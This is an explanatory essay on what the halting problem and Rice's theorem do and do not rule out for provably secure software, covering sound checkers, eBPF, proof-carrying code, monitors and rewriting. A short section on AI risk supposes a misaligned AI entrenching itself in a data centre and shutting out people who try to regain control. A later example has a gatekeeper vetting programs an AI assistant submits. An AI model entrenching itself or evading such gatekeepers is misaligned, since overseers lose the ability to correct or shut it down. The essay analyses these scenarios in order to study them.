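# Undecidability and Provably Secure Software: What the Halting Problem and Rice's Theorem Do and Do Not Rule Out

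## The claim that secure software cannot be proved

The halting problem is the question of whether a program will ever stop when run on a given input. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do when they run. Although neither theorem is about security, people cite both as the reason nobody can prove software secure, and some conclude that no AI, however capable, could make its own computers impossible to break into.

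The belief comes partly from the classroom. In *Does Not Compute*, Holzmann (2019) recalled that students of formal verification (the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should) learn almost at once that no foolproof method of analysing code can exist. In June 2022, elspood (2022) put the claim more bluntly in *Security Mindset*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion concerns AI risk. The post drew lessons for AI from two decades of attacking and defending computer systems, and one section was headed "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible".

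The text under that heading is milder. elspood had seen development teams write tests that exercised 95% of their code, and thought even this took heroic effort and fell well short of formal assurance. The post's one sentence on the halting problem says that it puts "a certain standard of formalism outside our reach" but excuses nobody from seeking the strongest assurance available. Most of the post's pessimism comes from experience. elspood guessed that only a few non-trivial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bounty for security flaws without a payout.

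Some of that experience, though, counts against the heading's claim of impossibility. elspood had spent years trying to eliminate whole classes of flaw and had found scalable solutions for roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications, usually by taking a dangerous tool away from developers. Buffer overflows, in which input runs past the memory reserved for it, disappeared from web applications once programmers there could no longer manage memory directly. Such a guarantee covers every program written with the restricted tools.

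In the comments, a reader called redlizard objected to the sentence about the halting problem. All that the theorem excludes, redlizard wrote, is an analyser that takes any piece of code and reliably answers "secure" or "insecure". An analyser with a third answer is perfectly possible: it confirms that some programs are secure, shows that others are insecure for a stated reason, and sends the rest back for improvement. Programmers could likewise ship code with a proof that a machine can check, and redlizard expected such proofs to reach very strong security properties for almost every program that anyone would want to run. Doing this in practice was "fiendishly difficult", and progress had been slow. But the halting problem was not what stood in the way. (redlizard did see a real limit for proofs about AI in Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own proofs,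 and called that concern fairly niche.)

elspood replied that the two of them were probably trying to make the same point, and proposed a narrower claim. Nobody can build a high-confidence checker for an arbitrary specification, but people can probably, with great difficulty, design systems that a program can check for the qualities they want, provided that they can define those qualities formally. redlizard agreed. The wording has a slip in it, since the theorems concern arbitrary programs rather than arbitrary specifications, but the concession is plain enough.

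They still differed on emphasis. elspood maintained that some formal proofs really are impossible, but granted that software could have formal guarantees for many or even all of the security properties people want, and already saw a path to many of those proofs. redlizard found the impossibility claim plausible and gave a difficult example. After the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that leak secrets through timing, redlizard had tried to work out how to prove a program free of such leaks, and "got mostly nowhere".

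### Why the answer matters for AI

An AI system might gain power that nobody gave it, and *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a forum question from a computer scientist, treats breaking into computers as one of the main ways this could happen. If nobody can ever prove software secure, an AI that defends its own software and networks always leaves a way in, whatever its aims. A stronger attacker might then get past an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what its developers intended, but people might also be able to get back into a data centre where a misaligned AI has entrenched itself. If proof is possible, an aligned AI can shut attackers out, but an entrenched, misaligned one might also close the software route, leaving its opponents to cut the power or use other physical means.

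The computer scientist who posed the question held that "unhackable systems are very possible" and pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. A respondent with about 25 years in security supported formal methods but thought the word "unhackable" greatly oversold them. The respondent argued that someone would have to specify correct behaviour for a huge system that keeps changing, and that an attacker could exploit hardware flaws that the specification leaves out. The questioner accepted nearly all of this, and neither of them appealed to the halting problem.

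### The terms, with one small example

A *program* is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. An example is an internet service that receives two positive whole numbers, adds them and sends back the result.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay on proof as a defence against attackers, gives two specifications for a service that adds numbers. The full one requires the service to return the correct sum for every request. The loose one requires only that any reply it sends be a positive number.

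Even the loose version does a surprising amount for security. An attacker who could run their own code inside the service could make it return zero, which would break the specification. A proof that the service meets the specification therefore also shows that no attacker can do this, even though the specification doesn't mention injected code. This helps with an old worry among security engineers, that attackers will find kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet. In the mailing-list argument *bumper sticker slogan for secure software*, Cowan (2006) pointed out that nobody had thought of SQL injection (smuggling database commands in through user input) until a few years before, and expected someone to discover another major class of attack within the next year or so. A defender who works from a list of known attacks will always be behind, but the proof for the adding service doesn't depend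 on such a list. However, the proof covers only the behaviour that the specification describes. A specification about outputs leaves open what an attacker might learn from the time each answer takes, which is redlizard's hard case again.

A *semantic property* is a property of what a program does when run, rather than of its text. For example, "never sends back zero" is a semantic property of the adding service, but "is under fifty lines long" is not. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, have the same semantic properties, however differently they are written.

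A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter explainer, gives the example "does x plus y equal z?" "Does this program finish within ten steps?" is also decidable, because a computer can run the program for ten steps and check. A footnote in the newsletter adds that this second question is not strictly about a semantic property, since it leaves open what the program does on inputs that take longer.

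A question is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually answers yes in every true case and never answers yes in a false one, though it may run forever in a false case. For example, one can confirm that a program that needs no input prints a zero by running it and answering yes as soon as a zero appears. If none has appeared after a year, the method still gives no answer, because the program may print one later.

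A checker is a program that reads other programs and approves or rejects them. A *sound checker* never approves a program that breaks the specification, and a *complete checker* approves every program that meets it. Suppose the specification is "never outputs zero", and a checker approves only those programs in which every output instruction prints a fixed positive number. This checker is sound but not complete, because it rejects every program that calculates its output, including harmless ones such as the adding service. A checker that approves everything is complete but useless. *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Strathclyde, concludes from the theorem that, for most programming languages, nobody can write an automatic checker that is both sound and complete, even for a property as simple as whether a program ever outputs 1.

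A *formal proof* is a list of statements, each of which is either an agreed starting point or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Here is an outline of one for the adding service. The numbers x and y are each at least 1, so x + y is at least 2. The service sends back x + y, so it does not send back zero.

A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. It might well reject the proof just given. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits and drop any digits that overflow, so 2,147,483,648 added to itself comes out as zero. If the rules describe that arithmetic faithfully, the third statement does not follow from the first two. The programmer could fix this bug by making the service refuse any number above 2,147,483,647. The sum of two accepted numbers then cannot overflow, and the checker accepts a proof that uses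 the new limit.

A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counted this as a reason to have language models write proofs. A model may produce nonsense steps, but the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The halting problem and Rice's theorem show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is secure. Such an algorithm would have to be right even about programs that an adversary wrote to confuse it. Someone who wants a provably secure program for a particular job needs only one program and a proof that it is secure. They may choose which program to prove secure and discard as many drafts as they like.

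Let S be the specification. The first question requires an algorithm A that, for every program P, outputs yes if P meets S and no if it does not. The second requires only one program P that does the job and a proof that P meets S. The theorems rule out A, but they leave open whether a suitable P and its proof exist, and for a great many jobs both do. A virus scanner that had to classify every program correctly would need A. A team building a web server, or an AI writing its own defences, needs only a suitable P and its proof.

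Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge drew this distinction when an academic paper argued from the halting problem that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) begins with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what this program will do, but if the impossibility argument applied to each individual program, nobody could. A co-writer of the response wrote in a forum thread, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, that the reasoning "proves too much", because it would follow that nobody can show any property of any program. The newsletter on undecidability describes a related misreading, in which people take the halting problem to mean that one can never tell whether a program will halt without running it, although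 for many programs one can.

CSER's comparison with mathematics is more than an analogy, because the halting problem grew out of a question about mathematics. As *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* recounts, David Hilbert had hoped for an algorithm that would determine the truth of every formal mathematical statement. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that there is none, but existing proofs remained valid and mathematicians went on proving things. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a version that a computer can check from end to end. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote this version in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Neither proof used or needed a general method for settling mathematical statements.

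The second question can still have a disappointing answer in a particular case. Undecidability means, as the newsletter puts it, that finding out whether a program has some property takes time and mental effort and may not succeed. Cowan granted in 2006 that provably correct code was possible, but put the cost at about $20,000 a line, with the total rising faster than the program's length, so that one program of 200 lines cost more than two of 100. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives from complexity theory, the study of how much work a computation needs, that correctness requires work which no tool can remove. These are the sceptic's better arguments, but they concern how much money and effort a proof takes, and that can change. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the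 compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, using a technique that had historically taken experts years.

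## Stating what the halting problem and Rice's theorem forbid

The halting problem has a short proof, and the proofs of Rice's theorem and of the newer results about security all build on it.

### A program that does the opposite

One program can take another's text as its input, as virus scanners do. Suppose somebody has written a decider, D. Given the text of any program P and any input x, D always stops. It outputs "yes" if P would eventually stop on x, and "no" if P would run forever. Anyone who had D could use it to write another program, G:

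```
G(p):
    if D(p, p) = "yes": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

G takes a program text p, uses D to find out whether p would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When G runs on its own text, D(G, G) has to output "yes" or "no". If it outputs "yes", G loops forever, and if it outputs "no", G stops, so D is wrong either way. The rest of G is a loop and a test that any programmer could write, so the assumption that D exists must be false.

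Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this proof to show that no method can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. Halting can be confirmed by running the program and answering "yes" when it stops. If some method could confirm every case of non-halting, one could alternate between running one step of that method and one step of the program. One of the two would eventually give an answer, so together they would form the decider D, which cannot exist.

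The construction fixes D first and then builds G to defeat that particular D. A different decider may judge the same G correctly. For any single program and input, a correct algorithm exists, because either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right. Finding out which is right may be very hard, but no individual program is undecidable, since the term applies to a question about infinitely many programs.

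### Rice's theorem and its proof

A semantic property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program, always stop, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property.

The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Call the property Q and suppose that D decides it. Let Z be the program that loops forever on every input, and suppose for now that Z lacks Q. Since Q is non-trivial, some program B has it. For any program P and input x, one can write this program:

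```
T(n):
    run P on x and ignore the result
    then do whatever B does on n
```

If P stops on x, T reaches its second line and behaves exactly like B on every input. Because Q is semantic and B has it, T has it too. If P runs forever on x, T never gets past its first line, so it behaves exactly like Z and lacks Q. D's answer about T therefore shows whether P stops on x. D takes only T's text as input, so nobody has to run T. D would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. If Z has Q instead, the same argument works with a B that lacks Q and with D's answers reversed.

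For the adding service, the property was "never sends back zero". Z has this property because it never sends back anything. B can be a program that always sends back zero. T then runs P on x and, if P stops, sends back zero. A checker that correctly decided whether any program has this property would therefore also decide whether P stops on x.

### A host, a guest and a safe

Pérez-Acle puts the same construction in a security setting. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether each may run. The specification is that a program must never open a certain safe. Now suppose that the assistant submits a host program that runs some guest program to the end and then opens the safe. The host runs the guest in isolation, so that nothing the guest does reaches the outside, and the safe can open only through the host's last line. The host therefore breaks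 the specification exactly when the guest stops. A gatekeeper that was right about every such host would decide the halting problem. (The construction comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper on superintelligence prompted CSER's response.)

This is an obstacle for anyone who has promised to admit every harmless program and refuse every harmful one, because an adversary can keep submitting hosts like this. It matters much less to someone writing their own host, who can delete the last line. The remaining program still runs arbitrary guests, and nobody can predict in general which guests will stop, but it contains no instruction that opens the safe. As long as the isolation works, the program is secure whatever the guest does.

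### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Rice's theorem needs all of its conditions, and each one that a defender can do without opens a way round it.

The theorem does not apply to a question about one program, or about any finite number of them. One example involves Turing machines, the simple model computers from Turing's 1936 paper, which each have a fixed number of internal states and an unlimited tape to write on. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) settles whether each machine with five states ever stops when it starts on a blank tape, and the proof checker Coq has confirmed the proof.

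A property of a program's text is often decidable even when it guarantees something about the program's behaviour. For example, a checker can read the code once to see whether it contains an instruction that opens the safe, and a program without one cannot open the safe. However, the checker also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

A language designer can go further and leave the instruction out of the language. Every program in the language then has the property "never opens the safe", so the property is trivial and a checker that always answers "yes" is correct. Buffer overflows disappeared from web applications in the same way, when web programmers lost the ability to manage memory directly.

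We can next drop the requirement that a checker always answer yes or no. If it may also answer "unknown", every yes or no it gives can be correct. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a small machine language. The methods classified 98.2% of the programs as safe or unsafe, all correctly, and left the rest undecided.

However, such a checker always fails to approve some safe program, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. Let q be a program that searches for evidence on which the checker would approve q, and opens the safe if it finds any. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, allows a program to refer to its own text.) If the checker approved q, q would open the safe, and the checker would not be sound. So a sound checker never approves q, and q is safe because its search never ends. The text of q is the checker's text plus a wrapper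 whose length hardly depends on the checker. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. Failing to approve q matters little to a defender, who has no need to run it.

Some checkers are allowed to make occasional errors. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that monitored each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures are weak evidence of how well such a test would detect an attacker's program, because random programs rarely run for long before doing something unsafe, while an attacker can delay the unsafe behavior for as long as they like.

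Finally, the question may concern a bounded run. "Does this program open the safe within its first million steps?" is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for a million steps and watch. But the check can be slow, since Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly that many steps on some programs.

### Rules that nobody can confirm from either side

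If the demand that the checker always stops is dropped as well, the question becomes which properties are confirmable. Pérez-Acle asks this separately about the programs that comply with a specification and the programs that violate it, and compares three specifications:

- **Safety:** the program never opens the safe.
- **Confidentiality:** the program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes exactly the same sequence of values in both cases.
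- **Response:** the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

Anyone can confirm that a program violates the safety property by running it until the safe opens, but no method can confirm every program that complies. Such a method would also confirm every host that complies. A host complies exactly when its guest runs forever, so the method would confirm every guest that runs forever, which is impossible.

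No general procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program that keeps its secret, or confirm a leak for every program that violates confidentiality. The limit on confirming compliance can be shown with a host program that runs a guest program and publishes the secret only if the guest halts. The host keeps the secret exactly when the guest runs forever, so confirming that the host complies would mean confirming that the guest never halts.

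Another host publishes a 0 at once when the secret is 0. When the secret is 1, it runs the guest first and publishes a 0 only if the guest stops. If the guest stops, both runs publish the same thing and nothing leaks. If the guest runs forever, one run publishes a 0 and the other stays silent, which reveals the secret. Confirming this leak again requires confirming that the guest runs forever. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when one run publishes a 3 where the other publishes a 5. Leaks that depend on one run staying silent are harder to confirm, because an observer can't tell a run that will stay silent from one that is slow.

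The same ambiguity appeared in Pérez-Acle's random programs. A test that compared the two runs after a fixed number of steps wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps, and quadrupling the length of the test did not reduce the number. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so the runs never matched when the test compared them.

The result for confidentiality depends on what the observer can see, and Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock. If the observer has a clock, leaks become confirmable, because the two runs of the second host differ at a definite step. But the specification also becomes stricter, because the program must keep its timing independent of the secret, a requirement that redlizard could not meet after Spectre and Meltdown.

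Response is also a property for which neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. One program, on input n, runs a guest program for n steps, then loops forever if the guest has stopped and answers 0 otherwise. It answers every input exactly when the guest never stops, and no procedure can confirm that in general. Another program ignores its input, runs the guest to the end and then answers 0. It fails to answer exactly when the guest never stops, so violations cannot always be confirmed either. If answers have a deadline, anyone can confirm a violation by waiting until the deadline has passed.

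Confidentiality and response are harder to decide than safety. Pérez-Acle proves that a device that correctly answered whether any ordinary program stops would be enough to decide safety for every program, but not confidentiality or response. Safety requires one endless check of whether the safe has opened yet, whereas response requires an endless search for an answer on each of infinitely many inputs.

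Proofs about particular programs remain possible for all three specifications. For example, a program that ignores its input, returns 5 and halts meets all three, and this can be proved in one line.

### What a finite record can settle

A single theorem explains these results. Pérez-Acle considers specifications that depend only on a program's visible behavior, meaning the actions it takes, the values it publishes and the answers it returns. A *finite record* lists the first few visible events on each of finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0, publishes 3 and then opens the safe". A program matches the record if its runs on those inputs begin with those events. According to the theorem, a category of programs is confirmable exactly when some algorithm can list finite records such that the category consists of the programs matching at least one of them.

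One direction is easy to prove. Given such a list, a checker can run the program on the inputs in each record, interleaving the runs so that one that never halts doesn't block the rest, and answer "yes" at the first match.

For the other direction, suppose a confirmable category contains a program p but not a program q, where q visibly does everything p does and more. A host can behave like p while running a guest out of view, then go on to q's extra actions if the guest stops. The host belongs to the category exactly when the guest runs forever, so a procedure that confirmed the host's membership would also confirm that the guest runs forever, which no procedure can do for every such guest. Therefore, any program that visibly does everything a member of a confirmable category does, and more, also belongs to that category.

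Now suppose that p belongs to the category but that no program showing only a finite part of p's behaviour does. This time, on input n, the host runs the guest for n steps and copies p only if the guest has not stopped by then. Otherwise it produces no output. If the guest ever stops, the host produces output on only finitely many inputs, so again the host belongs to the category exactly when the guest runs forever. Every member must therefore have some finite part of its behaviour that suffices for membership. An algorithm can list these parts by writing a small program for each possible finite record of behaviour and keeping the records whose programs the method confirms.

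"Has opened the safe" passes both tests because one finite record establishes it and no later action undoes it. "Never opens the safe" fails because a program that has done nothing so far may still open the safe. "Answers every input" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

A quick test for any specification of this kind is whether the program that never does anything visible complies. Unless the specification is trivial, the set of programs that share this silent program's verdict, whether compliance or violation, is not confirmable. Every other program does at least as much as the silent one, so if that set were confirmable, it would have to contain every program. Z played the same role in the proof of Rice's theorem.

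The finite-record theorem closely parallels the older Rice–Shapiro theorem, which concerns the function that a program computes. One can picture this function as a table of inputs and answers, with gaps where the program runs forever. If a property of such functions is confirmable, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of its table has it. Rice's theorem follows from this. If a property is decidable, both the property and its opposite are confirmable. The empty table has one of the two, and because it is part of every table, every function must have that one as well, so the property is trivial.

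Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the ingredients are classical, but the new theorem also covers what a program does while it runs. A gatekeeper needs to distinguish a program that opens the safe and then runs forever from one that does nothing, but both have the same empty table of answers.

Pérez-Acle also uses the theorem to advise people who write specifications to favor properties that a finite record can confirm, such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting". This advice is of limited use for security. A program can publish its attestation and misbehave afterwards, and most of what defenders want to guarantee is that something never happens.

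### A program whose safety is an open problem

The hosts so far have had unspecified guests. Pérez-Acle also gives a complete program that fits on two lines:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes: open the safe
```

Each test takes a finite time, since the program only has to try the primes below n. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program opens the safe when it reaches the first exception, and if there is none, it runs forever without opening the safe. Proving that it never opens the safe therefore means proving Goldbach's conjecture.

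Goldbach's conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (2026) described it as unresolved. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh announced a proof that month in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), but it does not settle the conjecture, because it applies induction on n to a claim about growth as n tends to infinity, which has no meaning for any single n, and derives exact equalities from approximate ones.

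凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture in September, with a proof checked in Lean. In that version, each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (2026) showed, assuming a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the full conjecture has at most roughly the square root of N exceptions up to N. Exceptions would then be rare, but a single one would be enough for the program to open the safe.

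Testing doesn't help much either. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. Pérez-Acle ran the program under tests of up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

Deciding whether a program halts can be hard even when the program is small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built a 4,888-state Turing machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and amateurs soon proposed versions with 47 and 31 states. Leng (2024) proved in Lean that a 27-state machine stops if and only if the conjecture is false, then reduced the machine to 25 states. The conjecture is still open, but a proof of it, combined with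 Leng's, would show that the machine runs forever.

This has just become possible for another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians can restate it as a claim that a program can test one case at a time, so one can write a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample. Nobody could have certified that program as safe until late 2026. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day it had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians ran the proof through independent versions of Lean, in case it exploited a bug in one of them, and used a separate tool to make sure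 that it had not redefined any key concept. The Riemann program was safe all along, and being able to prove this does not contradict the theorems of Turing and Rice.

Some programs are harder to prove safe than the Goldbach program. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a 748-state machine that encodes the consistency of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. It searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. A program that opened the safe when this machine stopped would then be safe, but proving it would require a stronger assumption than the standard axioms, such as the consistency of ZF.

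elspood was therefore right that some formal proofs are impossible, even for a single program. But a web server has no reason to search for contradictions in set theory, or for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, before it decides whether to hand over its keys. A gatekeeper that receives such a program can also refuse it without ever learning whether it was safe, and Pérez-Acle's results on admission start from that freedom.

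## Accepting only programs that a sound checker can approve

A gatekeeper that may refuse harmless programs has a much easier task than one that has to judge every program correctly, and Pérez-Acle works out how much easier. Let P be the set of all programs that meet the specification, and let O be the programs in P that the gatekeeper has to admit, for instance because its users need them. The gatekeeper admits some set A, and it does its job if

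O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. According to the admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting for ever, a confirmable A is enough. The proof takes two lines. The programs that a working gatekeeper admits form such a set, and anyone who has an algorithm for such a set can use it as the gatekeeper.

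Whether a suitable gatekeeper can exist therefore depends on O. If O is the whole of P, then A must equal P, which is impossible for "never opens the safe". But if the users only need two-instruction programs that load a fixed number and return it, a gatekeeper can recognise these from their text, and all of them meet the specifications for safety, confidentiality and response.

Making some programs optional isn't always enough, though. Suppose every program arrives tagged "mandatory" or "optional", and any safe program may carry either tag. Infinitely many requests are then optional, but the gatekeeper still has to admit every safe program tagged "mandatory", which is the original impossible task. Random choices don't help either. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that flips coins but never admits a forbidden program can do no more than an ordinary one that may keep programs waiting.

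### A checker with three answers

A small example shows how a sound checker works in practice. It has the three answers that redlizard described on LessWrong. Each program reads one number n, from 0 to 255, and can use a table with ten entries, at positions 0 to 9. The specification is that a program never reads outside the table. (Heartbleed, a flaw that alarmed much of the internet in 2014, was a fault of this kind: servers sent out whatever lay in memory beyond the end of a buffer.)

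The checker goes through the program line by line and tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each variable. For example, after the line "if n > 9: stop", the highest possible value of n is 9. If the position's range lies between 0 and 9 at every table read, the checker approves the program. If a range extends further, the checker runs the program on the lowest and highest values that n could have at that line. If either run reads outside the table, the checker rejects the program and reports the input. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

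```
Program 1:
    read n
    if n > 9: stop
    send table[n]

Program 2:
    read n
    if n > 10: stop
    send table[n]

Program 3:
    read n
    m = n - 10 * (n / 10)      (division rounds down)
    send table[m]
```

The checker approves Program 1 because n lies between 0 and 9 when the program reads the table. In Program 2, n can be as high as 10. The checker runs Program 2 on 0 and on 10, and the run on 10 reads position 10, just past the end of the table. The checker therefore rejects the program and reports input 10 as the reason.

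Program 3 calculates the last decimal digit of n, so m always lies between 0 and 9 and the program is safe. But the checker works out each range separately, without using the fact that both occurrences of n are the same number. It finds that n / 10 lies between 0 and 25, that ten times this lies between 0 and 250, and that m therefore lies between −250 and 255. Its two trial runs, on 0 and 255, read positions 0 and 5 without a fault, so the checker answers "unknown".

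The programmer can fix this by adding "if m < 0 or m > 9: stop" before the last line. The new test never stops the program, so the program behaves as before, but the test narrows the checker's range for m to 0 to 9, and the checker approves. The checker's designer could instead add a rule for last digits, which would help with this program, but some other safe program would still get "unknown".

The checker is sound because each range contains every value that the variable can have. Program 3 shows that it is incomplete. Trying all 256 inputs would avoid this problem for programs this small, but a program that reads 16 bytes has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs.

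### Type systems, eBPF and proof-carrying code

The most familiar sound checkers are type systems. The programmer or the compiler gives each variable a type, such as "number" or "text", and the compiler rejects any program that, say, multiplies a text by three. It also rejects a program that would do this only if the square of a whole number were negative, although that program can never make the error. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, classes type checkers as static analyses, which accept or reject a program before it runs. Its examples include JFlow, which checks where secret information may flow. No procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program that respects it, but a static analysis can confirm it for programs written to pass the analysis.

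Linux uses a sound checker to protect its kernel, the core of the operating system. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, but a verifier must approve each program first. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier follows the possible paths through a program and records what each register, a small storage slot in the processor, may contain. It rejects a program that copies register R2 into R0 and exits, because nothing has written to R2. Registers R1 to R5 become unreadable after a call to a kernel function, so a program that puts 1 into R6, makes a call and then reads R6 passes, but the same program using R1 fails.

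Like the toy checker, the verifier also tracks the range of values a variable could hold. When a program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier treats the value as at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other. Before reading from a network packet, a program must compare its position in the packet with the packet's end. If the comparison shows that at least 14 bytes remain, the verifier allows the program to read the last two of them.

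Programmers run into cases like Program 3 with this verifier. If a program moves its position in the packet by an amount that might not fit into 16 bits, the addition could overflow, so the verifier ignores any later comparison with the packet's end and rejects the read. A programmer who knows that the amount is always small has to make that limit explicit in the code. In one example from the documentation, the program shifts a 64-bit value 48 places to the left and then 48 places back, which clears all but the lowest 16 bits. The verifier can then determine that the value is at most 65,535.

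The verifier also rejects some programs for reasons that have less to do with danger, such as containing unreachable instructions, which could never do any harm. To save time, it skips a path when it has already accepted a more general case from the same instruction. The analysis also has to finish, and the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives a limit of one million instructions for the whole exploration. The verifier rejects any program that needs a longer analysis, even if the program is safe. In the terms of the admission theorem, the programs that pass form a decidable set A, and the kernel's developers have to keep that set large enough for what users want to do.

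Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, moves most of the work to the program's supplier. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it meets the recipient's specification. As Hamlen and colleagues describe it, the recipient checks that the proof is valid, that it concerns this particular program and that it establishes the right specification. If all three checks pass, the program can run without restrictions. The approach assumes that trustworthy code for checking proofs is easier to write than trustworthy code for finding them.

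A recipient can always check whether a given proof shows that a given program meets the specification, even when no algorithm can decide this from the program alone. Without the proof, the recipient could only try all possible proofs in turn, and that search would never end if none worked. The recipient must also reject every safe program that arrives without a proof. Some safe programs could never come with one. For example, if the recipient's proof system is set theory, no proof can accompany the program that searches for a contradiction in set theory.

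Compilers can produce the proof and the machine code together. When the source program might break the specification, such a compiler either rejects it or inserts run-time checks. Inserting checks changes what the program does, so the compiler is doing more than judging the program.

### Changing what the program does

A monitor runs alongside a program and intervenes when the program is about to break the specification. Suppose a host runs an unknown guest to the end and then opens the safe. No checker can correctly decide, for every such host, whether it will open the safe. A monitor can let all of them run and block the instruction that opens the safe if a host reaches it, so nobody has to find out in advance whether the guest stops.

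Program rewriting changes a program's text before the program runs. Hamlen and colleagues require the rewritten program to always meet the specification. If the original program already met it, they also require the new one to be equivalent to the original, for example by giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Rewriting can imitate many monitors by building their checks into the program.

They then compared static analysis, monitors and rewriting. Their definition of enforcing a specification requires a mechanism to prevent every violation and leave every compliant program unharmed, so a checker that sometimes rejects compliant programs does not qualify.

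| Specification | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable specifications. For example, an analyser can check what a program does in its first 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analyser can try every input of that length. It can't use this method to check that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer, because the write could happen at any time. A monitor can enforce that rule by watching the program run and intervening if it attempts the write.

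In the secret-file example, an untrusted program may list the files in a directory but must behave exactly as it would if the secret file were absent. This closely resembles Pérez-Acle's confidentiality specification, which is harder to decide than safety. A monitor could run two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and compare them. But the copies may do the same things at different speeds, and the monitor might wait forever for the slower one. A rewriter instead changes the directory-listing instruction to leave out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter thus enforces the specification without working out which programs would have broken it.

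Rewriting also cannot enforce some specifications, such as "stops on at least one input". A rewriter that enforced this one could be used to decide, for every program M, whether M stops on some input, which is impossible. Given M, one can write a program M′ that takes a number i and an input x, stops if M stops on x within i steps, and otherwise runs forever. M′ stops on some input exactly when M does. The rewritten version of M′ must stop on some input, so running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find a pair (j, y) on which it stops. One then runs M on y for j steps. If M stops, it meets the specification. If it doesn't, M′ runs forever on (j, y) while its rewritten version stops, so the two are not equivalent. Since a rewriter must return an equivalent program whenever the original meets the specification, M′ does not meet it, and neither does M.

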